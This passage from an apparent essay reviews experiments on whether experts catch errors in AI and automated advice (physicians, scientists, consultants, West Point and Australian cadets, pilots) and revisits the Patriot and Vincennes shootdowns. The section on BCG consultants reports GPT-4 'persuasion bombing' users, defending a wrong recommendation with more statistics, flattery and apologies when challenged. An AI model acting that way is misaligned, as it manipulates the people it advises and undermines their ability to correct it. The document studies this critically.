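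The results for wrong answers rest on small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which citations seemed convincing. The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already partly persuaded by the answer may have judged the passage more favorably. Questions on which a wrong answer looks well supported are probably also harder, and the physicians may have been less sure of their own answers to them. A stronger test would randomly attach good, irrelevant and contradictory passages to the same answers.

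Still, the result is a warning for any headquarters that requires its AI tools to cite sources. Suppose a draft says that a bridge will carry 70-ton vehicles and cites an engineer reconnaissance report. If the report doesn't exist, like the court cases some lawyers have cited from AI output, anyone who looks for it will find out. If the report is real and describes the bridge in detail, but gives the load limit of a different span, the officer has to find that sentence and notice that the limit is for the wrong span.

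Scientists should be unusually good at spotting errors in answers about their own research. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists asked a language model about papers they had written and assessed its replies. They noticed wrong and incomplete answers without prompting. The researchers then gave them a list of 20 kinds of error, which three other scientists had helped to produce in an earlier round. The list appeared to help them find problems they had missed, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations.

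In another case from the study, a scientist caught an omission. The scientist had asked how engineers first tested a microphone array before putting it into regular use. The reply was accurate as far as it went, but it left out the main test, which produced most of the lessons. A model developer who read the same reply also thought something important was missing, but only the scientist could name the missing test and see that the reply had mixed up the order of events.

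Radiologists and pilots did badly when a machine failed to mention something, but an author knows what a complete answer about their own paper should contain. An officer who ran last month's reconnaissance would have the same advantage when checking an AI summary of its findings. Few staff officers know the contents of a higher headquarters' order that well on first reading. The results also can't show how well the scientists told sound statements from wrong ones, because they describe how a few people worked and don't include a count of the sound statements those people rejected.

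### Noticing an error and correcting it

Spotting a wrong march time helps only if somebody corrects it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured the two steps separately. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw the scores and reasons a language-model system had given for the same videos. They recorded how far they agreed with each score and could change their own.

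The researchers had replaced some of the system's scores with false ones, each at least two points away from the original. They told the raters that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. Their analysis compares 26 planted errors with 80 scores that the system had got right or nearly right.

On a five-point scale, the raters' agreement averaged 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores. Because averages can hide a lot of overlap, Dong and colleagues also report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.77. This means that a randomly chosen rating of a planted error will show lower agreement than a randomly chosen rating of a correct score 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect detection 100%.

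If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the raters objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They let through 90% of the correct scores and 56% of the wrong ones. That 34-point gap puts them between officer A, at 20, and officer C, at 60. The size of the error mattered, as it had for misleading questions in the laboratory. Raters caught 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

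Those figures may slightly overstate the raters' ability to catch errors. The researchers had excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so an attentive viewer could in principle have verified every one. One error that did require such knowledge turned up by accident. A video about meiosis, a kind of cell division, placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. The AI system pointed this out, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation in the first round, and one had remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The raters knew about teaching, but catching this error required knowledge of biology. An executive officer who checks every annex in an order will sometimes also have to judge material outside their expertise.

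The raters changed their own scores in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error, and in 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize bad output without necessarily changing their ratings. The two figures are close, but they are weak evidence that people fail to act on what they notice, because the raters already had scores of their own. A rater who saw a false score of 5, disagreed with it and kept her original 2 responded correctly.

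An officer with a finished draft is in the opposite situation, because doing nothing leaves the error in the order. An experiment by Biro and colleagues, which Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarizes, worked in this way. Twenty primary care physicians dealt with 18 messages from patients, each with a reply that an AI system had drafted. Four of the drafts contained a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. The physicians could edit the drafts before sending them, and they came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*

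For each flawed draft, 35% to 45% of the 20 physicians sent it unchanged, and 13 to 15 failed to deal with the error adequately. Since at most nine sent any given draft unchanged, at least four must have edited it without fixing the error. Tracked changes in an AI draft are therefore poor evidence that someone has checked it. An officer can tidy a paragraph's wording, and feel that he has worked on it, without checking whether its figures are correct.

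The participants were qualified doctors handling ordinary correspondence, and three-quarters of them considered the drafts safe. The experiment can't show which physicians missed an error and which saw it and let it pass. It also had no group that wrote replies from scratch, and such a group might have made mistakes too.

People are probably less likely to make a correction if it takes more effort. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked the answers of several AI systems after examining their reasoning. In 50 cases they rejected one system's reasoning because it was circular or contained made-up claims, and in 49 of those they also ranked its final answer second or third. Moving an answer down a list takes little effort, but a captain who doubts one timing in a synchronized plan may have to rework six others and tell a colonel that the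 order will be late.

### Consultants who questioned the model

Asking the model about a doubt is a quicker way to resolve it. The main evidence on what happens when professionals do this comes from studies of management consultants, beginning with a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) a business case about which of a company's brands to back, chosen because GPT-4, then the leading model, tended to get it wrong. The case included a spreadsheet that looked complete, but notes from interviews contained details that changed the answer.

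About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right recommendation, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. Consultants who had been briefly trained to use the model were at the lower end of that range. These professionals did worse with the model than without it, whereas the trial in Pakistan could not establish this for its physicians. Graders also rated the AI users' arguments higher, even when the recommendations were wrong, so a partner who skimmed the results for quality of argument would have preferred some of the wrong ones.

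Current models are far stronger than GPT-4 and would probably solve that case, so the experiment is now useful mainly for showing how people behaved when a model failed. Randazzo and colleagues, including Dell'Acqua, later studied consultants who had tried to check GPT-4's answers. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes their analysis of 4,339 prompts by 72 BCG employees, who were using GPT-4 to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in.

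When a consultant asked for justification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics and reasoning for its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, compliments and assurances of transparency but kept the same recommendation. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. The researchers call this pattern persuasion bombing. In one reply, GPT-4 apologized for the confusion and wrote that the consultant seemed not to have provided any financial data.

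The logs are good evidence of what the consultants faced, but they don't establish how many gave in. Accounts also differ on the size of the study. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) mentions 244 consultants, which may be the larger group from which the 72 came.

The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task has a correct answer. If it has none, a model that defends its recommendation is doing what any business student might do. But the case closely resembles the one from 2023, which its designers built around a single right answer. The model's age is the better objection, because developers have since changed how their models respond to criticism many times, and some models have had the opposite fault of agreeing with whatever the user suggests.

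An officer can't tell whether an answer is right by challenging a model that argues equally well for right and wrong answers, or one that changes its answer whenever someone objects. An officer who doubts a march time will learn more by measuring the route. The researchers likewise advise professionals to check facts outside the chat, and suggest that organizations run separate AI systems to criticize the first one's output.

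Expertise might help here, because an expert can ask about the weakest point in an argument and recognize an evasive reply. It might also prolong the exchange and lead the model to give a more technical defence, which is harder to dismiss than a vague one. Neither consultant study compared senior and junior staff on this.

### People who consider themselves experts

Some experienced people avoid accepting wrong advice because they take little advice of any kind. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how readily 455 people accepted an AI system's recommendations on personal finance. They labelled 115 participants experts because they rated their own financial skills highly. None needed a qualification or a job in finance, so the experiment is about people who consider themselves experts.

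Each participant made eight decisions, first choosing an answer and then seeing whether the AI recommended a different one. Among people who received advice on every decision, self-rated experts switched to the AI's choice in 38.2% of their last two decisions, compared with 73.4% for the others in that group.

All of the advice was good, so these refusals may not reflect the scepticism a commander might want. The experiment can't distinguish officer B, who is strict about everything, from officer C, who can tell good advice from bad. Not every refusal was a mistake, either, because each question had two equally good answers, and if a participant had already picked one, the AI recommended the other.

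The self-rated experts also became less willing to accept advice as the session went on, although the AI gave them no bad advice and nobody told them whether their answers were right. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing a recommendation against one's own opinion. In a second version of the experiment, the AI declined to advise on two of the earlier decisions. The experts then accepted 53.3% of its final recommendations, up 15 points, while acceptance among the others fell to 68.1%.

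One explanation is that the experts were relieved of that effort, and their answers to a questionnaire about mental burden support this. But the researchers had also told participants in this version that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, so some experts may have taken the advice it did give more seriously.

A senior planner who has spent ten hours comparing AI suggestions with his own ideas may start rejecting the suggestions without reading them.

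## Experiments with cadets, officers and other security professionals

In experiments in Israel and France, military personnel gave less weight to information from an AI system than to information from a person. This makes them safer only if the advice they reject is mostly wrong, and researchers can test that only by giving people some wrong advice. One team did this at West Point and another at the Australian Defence Force Academy, but both tested cadets, who have not yet worked on a staff.

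### Friend or enemy at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries on an aircraft identification task. The cadets, who become second lieutenants when they graduate, did the task in May 2025, and the public did it in 2022. All the members of the public were 25 or younger and had attended university.

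Participants decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by checking the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten timed rounds followed, five easier and five harder. In most of these rounds, an AI system or a human analyst offered an identification after the participant had answered, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers decided at random whether this advice was right or wrong. They also varied whether they described the AI or analyst as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

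The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer. The cadets did so in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. On these figures, the cadets look like officer C, who accepts fewer errors without rejecting more good advice.

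### What the percentages count

The percentages are hard to interpret because the researchers divided by 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is about the number of easier rounds in which each group received any AI advice. In roughly half of those rounds the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow.

Kahn and colleagues also separately analyzed the 870 trials in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets still did better by about the same proportion, but both rates are about twice as high as the first set of figures suggests.

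These figures probably understate the cadets' advantage. Wrong advice can't mislead someone who has already given the same wrong answer. If the public made more mistakes in their first answers, as they did in practice, they had fewer right answers to give up.

The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. If half of the advice was right, the cadets failed to switch to right advice about 89% of the time and the public about 90%. But the count of algorithm aversion appears to include people who had already identified the aircraft correctly and so had no reason to switch. This makes the published conclusions unreliable, both that the two groups were equally averse and that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

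A rough estimate of how often people accepted a correction is possible by assuming that exactly half of the advice was right.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched from a right answer to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 | 718 |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice (estimate) | about 29 | about 78 |

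On this estimate, the AI corrected the cadets slightly more often than it misled them, even though they probably had fewer mistakes to correct. It misled members of the public nearly twice as often as it corrected them. The cadets' estimate could easily be off by ten trials in either direction, so it only weakly suggests that they were better than the public at telling right advice from wrong.

### Did training make the difference?

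Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on an index of AI knowledge. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), goes further, but the researchers didn't train anyone. They tested each cadet once and had no comparison group of cadets who had missed the AI teaching.

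The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is little better than guessing between the two possible answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, even from a source they don't trust much. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice simply because they could see it was wrong.

The adjusted analysis was meant to correct for this difference, and the cadets still did better. However, five practice pictures measure skill poorly. One person can get four right by luck, and another can miss two while still learning what a tapered wing looks like. Adjusting for such a rough score removes only part of a real difference in skill.

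The same analysis casts some doubt on the explanation based on AI education. Once it separated cadets from the public, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. If knowing about AI protected the cadets, it should also have given some protection to members of the public who knew a lot about it.

The two surveys were three years apart. The researchers argue that this doesn't matter, because the pictures were the same and the average person still knows little about AI. But by 2025 the cadets had heard a great deal about chatbots inventing things, and members of the public tested in the same month might have been warier too. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 whom the course director had emailed, and they expected to make decisions like these in their careers, which could have made them look harder at the pictures.

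The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. Whether the source was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The public hardly responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust, and preferring a tested system would usually be sensible outside an experiment. But the researchers had assigned the description and the accuracy separately, so "extensively tested" advice was wrong just as often. Similarly, official approval of a model may indicate something about its average performance, but it can't show an officer whether the march time in a particular draft is right.

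None of this is evidence about subject expertise, because everyone learned the task from a short guide and five pictures, and no group had years of practice in aircraft recognition. The cadets were also younger than almost any officer who would check a brigade's orders. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The researchers recommend testing mid-career and senior officers.

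Defense One also describes the cadets as less likely "to trust a mistaken chatbot", but the experiment didn't use one. The advice was a single sentence identifying the aircraft as friendly or enemy, without reasons. The experiment also couldn't test omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

### A little knowledge of AI

The public's results came from a much larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people's combined knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI affects their reliance on it, using 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries. They predicted a curve. People who know nothing about a new technology tend to fear and reject it. Those who know a little feel that they understand it but don't yet know how it fails. People who know a lot should be able to tell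 when to use it and when to check.

The results largely followed that prediction. People with the least background were slightly averse to AI advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, but this over-reliance levelled off towards the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a shallow grasp of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

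This result is uncomfortable for an army that has just given chatbots to everyone. A captain who has used a language model for a month to write emails could be more likely to accept wrong advice from it than a captain who has never used one or an officer who has studied how the models work. The captain with no experience may read the model's draft with suspicion, and the officer who has studied the models may know which parts to check.

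There is little evidence for the upper end of the curve. The survey measured knowledge with two quiz questions, and only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both correctly. The rest of the index came from questions such as whether people had programming experience, followed news about AI or had used a translation website. The people at the top of the scale were well informed compared with the general public, but few can have been specialists. The researchers also didn't assign anyone a level of knowledge, so people with different backgrounds in AI may have differed in other ways.

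This index also doesn't measure experience with a particular tool, since none of its questions covered whether people had seen one fail. The students in Manzey's life-support experiment became more careful after watching their aid give one wrong diagnosis. An officer would probably learn different things from a month of pleasant use and a month in which the tool invented a phase line, but both would count as familiarity.

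Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along the curve, towards good judgment about AI. The finding that AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice may still be consistent with this, because they tested for a straight-line relationship, and such a test can miss a curve that rises and then flattens or falls.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed civilians partly because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to perform differently at identifying aircraft. The cadets in the other experiment performed very differently from those civilians, both in practice and when the advice was wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the curve to officers until someone has measured it in them.

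### Gunners who ignored the labels

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, gave 81 Australian cadets a more realistic task in 2024. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In some clips a person came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera, and in others a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The cadets could shoot by clicking the mouse, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

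Some clips had boxes and labels like those that object-recognition software adds to a camera feed. The researchers made some of the labels correct and others incorrect, and left the remaining clips unlabelled. They compared how often the cadets made the right decision.

Cadets did about as well with wrong labels as with right ones or none, and the differences were not statistically significant. The object the person carried mattered far more. In the sharper version of the cabin clips, the published estimates imply that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the person had a camera, wrongly shooting in the rest of the camera clips.

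These cadets were safe from wrong labels, but only because they seem to have ignored all labels. They accepted right and wrong advice about equally. They did poorly with the camera, so correct labels could have helped them considerably there. The analysis averaged the effect of labels across all the clips, so it could have missed a benefit limited to the camera. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

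Dobos and colleagues told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, and suggest that some cadets disregarded the labels for that reason. But such a warning doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Another explanation is that people trust what they can see for themselves over a machine's description of it, which wouldn't help an officer who has only the description.

The researchers didn't compare cadets with experienced soldiers, so their result can't show whether experienced soldiers would have looked at the labels more selectively or spared more of the people with cameras.

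### Strikes recommended by a machine

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, by far the largest of these military samples. Their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

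*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. More detailed information eliminated this difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although legal scholars often assume that people will approve whatever a targeting system recommends.

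Shereshevsky's account compares how often people approved strikes recommended by humans and by machines, and mentions no recommendation that was objectively wrong. Such a comparison measures reluctance to follow the machine. If personnel approved 85% of strikes recommended by a human and 80% of those recommended by a machine, they would be averse to the machine but still approve most of its recommendations, and the approval rates would not show whether they were refusing the bad ones.

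It is also unclear why more detail closed the gap. Participants may have checked the evidence and found that it supported the strike. But detail can also reassure people who don't check it, as the written explanations did for laypeople judging moles. The abstract describes "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. A direct test would include some targets whose details don't support the conclusion and measure whether people approve those less often.

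The setting may have made participants more careful than they would be at work. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. A participant who answers a few questions about civilian deaths has time to reflect on each one. Shereshevsky points out that an AI system could produce fifty targets a day, while a human process might find a hundred a year. The results from the Moses questions and the steady engine monitor suggest that people would examine the fiftieth target less closely than the first, especially if the first 49 had been sound.

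The effect of collateral damage matters for staff work too. If people become warier of machines as the stakes rise, they may be least wary of documents that look routine, such as a fuel consumption table or a road reconnaissance summary. But a wrong bridge load in such a document can still send a tank onto a bridge that cannot carry it.

### A controller and a drone

Only the French experiment compared people with clearly different amounts of military experience. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) tested 37 student pilots (average age about 24) and 37 operational pilots and navigators (average age about 38). The older group served in fighter squadrons and had flown close air support, in which aircraft attack ground targets near friendly troops.

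In each of 64 trials, the participants saw two satellite images of different places, both fitting the description of a target. One image came from a human controller on the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. A gauge showed each source's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The participants had five seconds to choose an image.

The researchers expected the older, operational group to prefer the AI, partly because a 2012 study had found that people working at an air base, with an average age of 36, relied more on an automated aid as risk increased. Instead, when both sources were equally reliable, the operational group chose the controller's image 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the students. The paper's abstract describes the preference as stronger among the experts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

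The trials in which one source was more reliable are more informative. The figures below, calculated from the published choices, show how often each group accepted the AI's image.

| | Operational pilots and navigators | Student pilots |
|---|---|---|
| AI's image chosen when the AI was more reliable | 72% | 63% |
| AI's image chosen when the controller was more reliable | 11% | 24% |
| Gap | 61 points | 39 points |

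The operational pilots were better than the students at following whichever source was more reliable, and the difference was statistically significant. They took more of the AI's advice than the students did when its stated reliability was higher and less when it was lower, so they were not simply prejudiced against the AI.

But the aircrew were comparing reliability ratings. Because the researchers had balanced the pairs of images so that neither looked like the better choice, and no image was objectively wrong, nobody could use knowledge of terrain or targets to catch an error. The experiment shows that experienced aircrew make good use of a reliability rating when they have one. A language model's draft doesn't come with a trustworthy rating for each sentence, so the officer has to judge how reliable each one is.

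The groups differed in more than flying experience. The operational group was about 14 years older, and many of its members had probably worked with human controllers they trusted. Marchand and colleagues suggest that real missions may have made this group more aware of the risk, and squadron training may standardize how people respond to their sources.

A preference for human sources could be of little use in a headquarters, where a captain can ask a model for an estimate, tidy the wording and send it to the operations officer under his own name. The operations officer then takes it as the captain's advice and has no reason to apply any wariness he has about AI.

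### Forecasters who kept their own answers

Reluctance to take advice can reduce accuracy, and the clearest example among security professionals comes from forecasting. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that laypeople often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. In one experiment they also tested national security professionals who made forecasts in their work for the US government.

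Participants made estimates, saw advice and could then revise their answers. The professionals moved less towards the algorithm's advice than the laypeople did, and this made their final answers less accurate. They also gave little weight to advice from people, so the reason seems to be confidence in their own judgment more than suspicion of algorithms.

These professionals, who are paid to predict, showed the same fault as officer B. The researchers hadn't planted errors in the advice, so they didn't test whether the professionals' independence would also protect them from bad advice. It might, but an officer who keeps his own answer whatever the advice is protected only to the extent that his answer is right.

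Forecasters and officers who predict an enemy's moves both get late and ambiguous feedback, which Kahneman and Klein blame for overconfidence. The professionals' stubbornness may therefore better predict how officers treat AI advice about the enemy than how they check a march table.

Ignoring correct advice from a machine can be as dangerous in combat as following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from their combat system.

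### What officers say they trust

Senior officers have taken part in surveys more often than in experiments where they accept or reject advice. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey was a conjoint experiment. It asked officers about imaginary AI systems that might support decisions at the highest level of war, and varied several features of the systems at once to estimate how much each feature mattered.

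The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control over it and when it was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the chance of success. Rank made only a limited difference. Lushenko concludes that the results contradict the view that military personnel uncritically defer to machines.

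The survey shows that these officers have considered opinions about which systems deserve trust, but not what they do when a trusted system is wrong. The airline pilots with the false fire message and the radiologists in Gaube's experiment relied on advice more than their stated opinions of it would suggest. War college students may be more consistent, but only an experiment with wrong advice could show that.

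In the West Point data, cadets leaned slightly against the statement that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public leaned clearly in favour of it. Yet a person's general opinion of AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

Surveys also encourage people to give the answers expected of them. Officers at a war college know that they are supposed to keep control of a machine. Lushenko notes that the wish to behave as others expect is likely to be powerful in the military, where leaders set the culture. A questionnaire could therefore record a headquarters' official attitude to AI even if its staff routinely paste AI output into orders.

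### Soldiers working with a language model's answers

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, German researchers Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) came closer to staff work by giving soldiers written answers from a language model. They tested deepCOM, a tool that answers questions about a collection of documents, cites its sources and summarizes each report. The 29 participants whose results they analysed were active-duty soldiers aged 20 to 33, all studying for a master's degree in intelligence and security at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich.

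The soldiers had half an hour to answer a commander's questions about the poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun, Syria, in April 2017, using 50 news articles that included conflicting accounts. Fourteen had the AI functions, and the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Those with AI scored an average of 18.2 points, and the others 11.5. The AI group did clearly better on questions with short factual answers, but on questions that needed an argument, the difference could have been due to chance.

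The soldiers also judged how likely various statements about the attack were to be true. Soldiers with AI came closer to the judgments of seven experienced military analysts, but were no more confident in their sources than those without it. This is mildly encouraging, since a tool that raised confidence more than accuracy would make errors harder to catch.

The test included two trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the right answer was none. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and "none" was a possible right answer. The AI search got both wrong. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always finds some passage that could answer the question, even when the documents contain no answer.

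Like the Moses questions, these had a false premise, and deepCOM supplied evidence that seemed to fit it. A staff officer could easily ask such a question by accident. If she asks which unit will secure the northern crossing and the division's order doesn't assign one, the right answer is that no unit has been assigned. An answer that names the nearest plausible battalion hides this gap, which is the most important fact about the order.

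Readers can't tell from the published scores how many soldiers repeated the tool's wrong answers and how many opened the source and noticed the problem. Had the trial recorded this, it would have included a small test of whether soldiers catch fluent errors. The AI group's higher overall score doesn't show that they did, because a tool can help with nineteen questions and still mislead people on two.

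The trial also did not test whether expertise helps. The seven analysts had served for an average of 21.5 years, but they worked without the AI functions or a time limit, taking nearly four hours on average. The researchers used the analysts' answers to decide what counted as correct. Giving a second group of analysts the same tool and half hour as the students would show whether they caught the false premises more often. Including the ordinary search would show how many of their errors they would have made without the AI.

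In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) connected language models to a simulation in which people protected a sensitive site from intruders and other threats. The assistant suggested which unit to send next and answered questions about its suggestions. The ten participants worked for the company that made the simulation, and none reported any military experience, so the results are not direct evidence about officers.

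Those participants did no better with the assistant than without it. They used it relatively little, and it distracted them, especially when many threats appeared at once. A low rate of following AI advice may therefore mean that officers judged the advice to be wrong, or that they were too busy to read it. To distinguish the two, a test of officers would need to record whether they opened the advice and what they checked it against.

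Armed forces could collect some of this information from the tools their staffs already use. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring how AI affects its users. A former senior official who had worked on putting AI into combat settings said such monitoring may not have been put in place, and blamed the speed of deployment.

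## What experienced people did in accidents, court filings and long-term use

Armed forces investigate fatal accidents in detail, though they may know little about how their staffs use AI from day to day. Two of the best documented accidents involve computerized air-defence systems. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews shot down friendly aircraft after their Patriot system reported missiles that weren't there. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner while their screens showed its altitude correctly. Both cases show how trained people used a machine's output under pressure, although neither involved a language model and the crews had minutes or less to decide.

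### Two Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, the crew of a Patriot battery, which combines radar, computers and missile launchers, was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The object was actually a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The crew sent an identification query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

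The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery lacked one set of codes, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. If the battery's crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

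The same summary calls the crew "fully trained", but their training had focused on reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system rather than on recognizing false alarms. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained and says the unit had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before, which gave them another reason to trust the system.

*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army's study of the human side of these accidents, explains how the second shootdown happened. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The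 missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Knowing more about ballistic missiles might not have helped that officer. He needed to remember what that system would do in that mode, which is closer to experience with the tool than to expertise in the subject.

The Patriot crews were qualified, but few can have been experts. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions and trained them through "rote drills". Crews who performed the drills well believed they were ready for combat. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training didn't cover this. The accidents therefore show what can happen when people learn a routine without learning how it fails, but they don't show that a veteran crew would also have fired.

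### An airliner on the *Vincennes*'s screens

The US Navy ship *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system that does much the same job as Patriot. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes.

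Early in the flight, a sailor's identification equipment picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had set the equipment to the area around the airfield, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. It soon disappeared and did not return. The ship's main radar system recorded only the airliner's code, which was different. But the sailor had announced an F-14, and the crew kept that classification. Only one officer questioned it, suggesting that the aircraft might be commercial.

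The captain had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but held off, while no one answered the ship's radio warnings. As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. His own display would have shown it climbing steadily. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed these reports on without checking the display in front of him. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, calls this adviser an "experienced and highly qualified officer". The adviser explained that he had worked with the people making the reports and knew they were reliable.

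Kahn and colleagues treat the case as a bias against automation because, they say, Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says in his review that Aegis measured the aircraft's flight accurately but couldn't identify types of aircraft, and that no sensor reading clearly ruled out an F-14. On this account, the crew had no correct identification from Aegis to reject. They believed one stray signal from their equipment, and then a colleague who misreported the altitude, which they could have checked by glancing at a screen.

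Investigators also asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the petty officer reported a descent that his display didn't show. The two experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects information that doesn't fit. The airline pilots who remembered signs of a fire that their simulator had never shown made a similar mistake.

The two reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it settled the decision, because the ship was already in combat and an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was approaching it and ignoring its warnings.

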